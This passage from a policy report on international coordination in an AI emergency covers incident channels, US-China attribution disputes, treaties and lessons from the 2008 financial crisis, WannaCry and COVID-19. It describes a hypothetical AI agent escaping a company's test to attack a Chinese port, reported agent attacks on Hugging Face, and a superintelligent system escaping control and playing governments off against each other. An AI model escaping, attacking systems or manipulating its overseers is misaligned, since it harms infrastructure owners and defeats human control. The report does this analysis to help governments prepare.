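No hospital uses all the affected software, and attackers wouldn't try every flaw on every hospital, so the real odds would be better than this. But even a well-run organisation would probably miss a few repairs. It would have to guess which flaws mattered most and limit the damage an intruder could do.

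Much of the coordination would run through existing networks. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) and its Asia-Pacific counterpart, APCERT, connect the teams that handle computer attacks in different countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' preparations. Its criteria include membership of such an organisation, a signed information-sharing agreement that explicitly covers AI, and multinational exercises with AI scenarios.

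These networks can pass on a warning quickly, but they can't install fixes or decide who gets early access to a model like Mythos. Anthropic made that decision for Project Glasswing, so access would depend on a single institution, as access to dollars depends on the Federal Reserve.

The pattern could depend on where the vulnerable software ran. If most of it ran in the data centres of a few cloud companies, they could repair it for all their customers at once, and the emergency would look more like a dollar shortage. If it ran in old ventilators, water pumps and factory machines, thousands of owners would have to act, and many wouldn't.

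### An incident that the United States and China explain differently

Suppose the computers that run a large Chinese port fail, and investigators trace the attack to a data centre in Virginia. Washington replies that an AI agent escaped from a company's test. Beijing has the damaged computers, the American company has the records of what the agent did, and neither government trusts the other's account. The UN Security Council can't settle the dispute because both governments have a veto.

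None of the older cases fits this one well. In 2008 nobody doubted that there was a shortage of dollars, and governments could fight COVID-19 while they argued about its origin. At the port, the argument about the cause is the main danger, because a government that believes it is under attack may retaliate.

A phone call from Washington would help only if it counted as evidence of innocence. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. They assume that the Americans would always call to explain a real accident, but would also call after 80% of deliberate attacks, to hide their responsibility. After the call, the officials should put the chance of a deliberate attack at:

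(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

The call has changed very little. Now suppose the Americans also hand over technical records, and Chinese experts think they could have faked such records in only 10% of deliberate attacks:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real ones. What a government sends through an incident channel matters more than having the channel. Timing also matters, because a warning that reached Beijing before anyone there had noticed the attack would be unusually convincing. A real attacker has little reason to reveal an attack early.

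Presidents Trump and Xi share an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, which could give officials time to examine such records before retaliating. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

If the same agent had also attacked a Brazilian port and an American bank that night, a deliberate American attack on China would be much less plausible. Technicians in all three countries could then work on stopping the agent without first agreeing on who was to blame. Researchers stopped WannaCry long before governments formally attributed it to a group linked to North Korea.

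### Who would take the lead

The events of June 2026 favour the view that one government or company will act for everybody. A few mostly American companies control the strongest models, and Washington has shown that it can have one withdrawn within hours. Neither a developer nor its government needs foreign agreement to act. Self-interest can be enough reason to lead, as in 2008, when the Federal Reserve rescued foreign banks largely to protect American markets. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a framework for advanced AI that the United States would adopt first, according to Globethics' *A sense of urgency and the fear of the unfolding dawn*.

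However, a government that acts out of self-interest may overlook everyone else, and Washington didn't warn its allies in June. It also could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, or convince Beijing without help that an attack was an accident.

A multilateral response works better when nearly every government must act, because governments need somewhere to agree on what to do. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a TIME article, the legal scholar Jon Truby argues for putting the United Nations in charge. He says an AI emergency would not stay within one alliance, and a UN system would help countries with little AI expertise and put legal limits on emergency powers. A multilateral process can be quick, as when the WHO declared the H1N1 emergency in seven days. But Wilkinson and colleagues warn that when the UN works by consensus, it may agree only on the least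 that everyone can accept.

The US government also has little wish to take part. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). Xi asked the same audience to unite to keep trade and technology open.

The two presidents sounded closer in their own meeting that day. According to China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). In the same report, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

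These positions conflict less than they seem to. Trump rejected worldwide regulation, and Xi asked him for coordination between two countries, so both could accept an agreement that left out the United Nations. It would need only two signatures and would cover the governments with authority over most of the leading developers. It is also the only arrangement that could do much about the port in the example above.

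Mistrust could still ruin a bargain between the United States and China. In the week of the summit, Washington closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies use billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips remotely. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations. A bargain would also do nothing for Kenya or Brazil unless Washington or Beijing chose to share its warnings with them.

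Informal networks of engineers have the best record for speed. They stopped WannaCry from locking more computers on the day the attack began, and they can work together even when their governments are on bad terms. Wilkinson and colleagues think that a narrow technical crisis is easier to coordinate than a broad one, because people accept the authority of experts. But engineers can't order a developer to shut down a model or a cloud company to disconnect it, and they might not find a kill switch like the one in WannaCry.

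More than one of these expectations could come true in the same emergency. The developer and outside engineers would nearly always act first, because nobody else would know enough. The US government would probably follow within days if the model were American. The United Nations would matter most in the weeks after that, especially to countries that nobody had contacted.

### Whether a crisis would make governments cooperate

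Wilkinson and colleagues argue in a Chatham House paper that governments may not agree on binding AI rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry through treaties. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to the weights and training of its models. A severe crisis might change both governments' minds, but only for a short time, so anyone who wants good rules should prepare the agreements and institutions beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues don't hope for a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best".

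Cold War tensions had blocked binding rules on nuclear safety, but governments adopted a treaty on the early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986. They negotiated it through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957.

Most of their lessons come from the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. They attribute the success of the 2008 response to four conditions that held at once: all the major economies were suffering, experts understood the cause, institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. Lasting reforms followed, including stricter capital rules for banks and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. COVID-19 did enough damage to force governments to cooperate, but they argued about its origin and competed for vaccines, and the WHO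 was too weak to lead them.

Their description of 2008 fits the autumn of that year better than the crisis as a whole. In 2007 the ECB still wanted the dollar shortage to look like an American problem, and it became clear that the harm was shared only when Lehman failed, more than a year after the trouble began. An AI emergency may give governments much less time to recognize that they share the harm.

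There was more preparation before COVID-19 than they suggest. They say there were no institutional foundations to build on, but the WHO had a binding treaty, a procedure for raising the alarm and direct contact with every government. It lacked supplies, money and any means of making governments act. Preparing an institution may therefore achieve little unless it also controls something others need, as the Federal Reserve does.

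Wilkinson and colleagues also say that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international architecture. Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. But the agreement isn't in force, and the United States, the WHO's most powerful member, says it has left, so the pandemic may have weakened the system as much as it strengthened it.

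Three cases chosen for their variety can't show how often a crisis leads to cooperation, and Wilkinson and colleagues admit that AI could follow the same pattern as climate change, where years of damage have produced only inadequate promises. Governments can also cooperate without a crisis. The blog The Option Space cites the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, both negotiated before any major disaster, but says AI will probably be harder because of commercial competition and polarised politics.

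The Option Space explains the mixed record with the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when an undeniable problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. A crisis can supply the problem, and most of Chatham House's recommendations would help supply the solution, but the politics may still be unfavourable when the crisis comes.

The events of 2026 are a small test of the argument. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the EU opened an investigation, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel. Wilkinson and colleagues would expect this kind of progress, although nobody has shown that the attack led to the channel. Neither step created a binding international rule, and in November Trump was still promising to oppose such rules. The incidents may have been too small to change his mind.

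*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, is more pessimistic. It argues that developers retrain a model until its strange behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong, so the world is poorly prepared to learn from a warning. OpenAI did reconstruct the Hugging Face attack in some detail. But finding out why a model behaves as it does is harder than finding out what an agent did, and preventing a different accident would require knowing why.

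### What governments could prepare

Most proposals for an AI emergency would improve one or two parts of the response and leave the others as they are.

| Proposal | What it would help with | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and national contact points | Telling other governments | The first evidence, which companies usually have |
| A body that can declare an AI emergency | Deciding | Any means of making governments or companies act |
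| Crisis mandates for AI institutes | Judging the danger and sending experts | Authority over developers, and China's participation |
| Ready-made agreements | Compliance | The will to sign them |
| Existing treaties | Warnings and mutual help | Rules for stopping an AI system |

Truby has the most developed plan for declaring an emergency. He would reserve the term for exceptional events in which the building, use or failure of an AI system threatens serious cross-border damage that no country could handle alone. His definition would include events where AI is only one suspected cause, which would avoid the difficulty Gomez and colleagues had with the ricin plot, where nobody had confirmed AI's role.

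Another part of the definition could exclude too much. One company could stop the model that writes flawed software, so a lawyer might argue that the event was within a single country's capacity, even though customers in the other 79 countries would still need a warning.

A declaration would also need consequences, like the vaccine contracts that the 2009 influenza announcement triggered. An AI declaration could release developers' confidential reports to other governments, or give national cybersecurity agencies access to a defensive model. But automatic consequences make a false alarm more expensive, as in 2009, when governments were left with vaccine they didn't need.

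Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving national AI institutes formal duties in a crisis and forming rapid-response teams from their staff. The institutes are a sensible choice because they already test models together and their agreements with developers give them access that other public bodies lack. But they are small. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it founded its institute in 2023, and Wilkinson and colleagues say the major laboratories spend more than that in a week. They also suggest starting with countries that already share intelligence, which would be quicker but would leave out China, whose cooperation matters most in a dispute about who attacked whom.

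Governments would also need legal powers of their own. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that each government decide in advance which events would allow it to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a model, and that courts be able to review its actions. With such rules, the US government might not have had to use export controls in June 2026 for a purpose they suited poorly.

Ready-made agreements save time on drafting. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators that warm the climate. A full draft existed years before governments adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment. The example supports having a draft, but it also shows that political agreement can take years even when a good draft exists.

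Some draft treaties for AI already exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban the development of systems above a set amount of computing power and require governments to test emergency plans and open new communication channels. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a general treaty with separate protocols for particular dangers. Separate protocols look more useful in an emergency, because a government that rejected a limit on computing power could still sign a protocol on warnings.

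By September 2008, the Federal Reserve had already lent money under its swap contracts. A draft treaty is weaker preparation because nobody has tried it out, so it may have gaps on the first day.

Truby argues that governments already have most of the legal tools they need. Besides the International Health Regulations, he points to treaties that require rapid notice of nuclear accidents, agreements that let relief workers bring in satellite equipment, and cybercrime conventions with 24-hour contact points. The cybercrime contacts are the best match for an AI system that breaks into computers. However, they exist to help police gather evidence, and China hasn't joined the oldest of these conventions, the Budapest Convention.

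Using existing bodies is at least realistic. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 proposals for new AI organisations and treats emergency response as one of seven models for them. It warns that such proposals often underestimate how strongly governments now prefer to extend old institutions. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, nevertheless argues for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency would support common standards for reporting incidents and give governments a trusted place to share information about risks, but would not license every model. It would help countries that now hear about incidents from the news, provided that developers' home governments shared what they knew.

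Truby's second article for TIME considers a superintelligent system that escapes human control. As the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes it, he wants a single authorised channel for communicating with the system and containing it. He fears that separate reactions by governments and companies would be dangerous, which is reasonable if the system could play them off against each other. But a single channel for containment could also fail or be slow. Hutchins registered the address that stopped WannaCry without asking permission, and a rule that required him to ask would have delayed him by hours.

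Access gets less attention than the other parts. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend regional crisis centres and shared laboratories for countries with little expertise, and note that these countries had limited influence over the financial reforms after the 2008 crisis. A standing agreement on who may use the strongest defensive models in an emergency would be closer to a swap line. National cybersecurity agencies could apply, meet the security requirements and learn the terms before an emergency, as central banks do with the Federal Reserve.

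Some useful preparation doesn't need a treaty. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that arrangements for nuclear safety, pandemics and cybersecurity all include a commitment to notify others, procedures that work together, and permanent places to meet. It argues that openness about each organisation's plans may be enough to improve coordination without legal commitments, and recommends working through scenarios to see whose actions depend on whose.

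Exercises like these are cheap and can expose simple failures before those failures do harm. A single joint exercise would probably have shown OpenAI that it needed a better contact address for the Australian government than a general public inbox.
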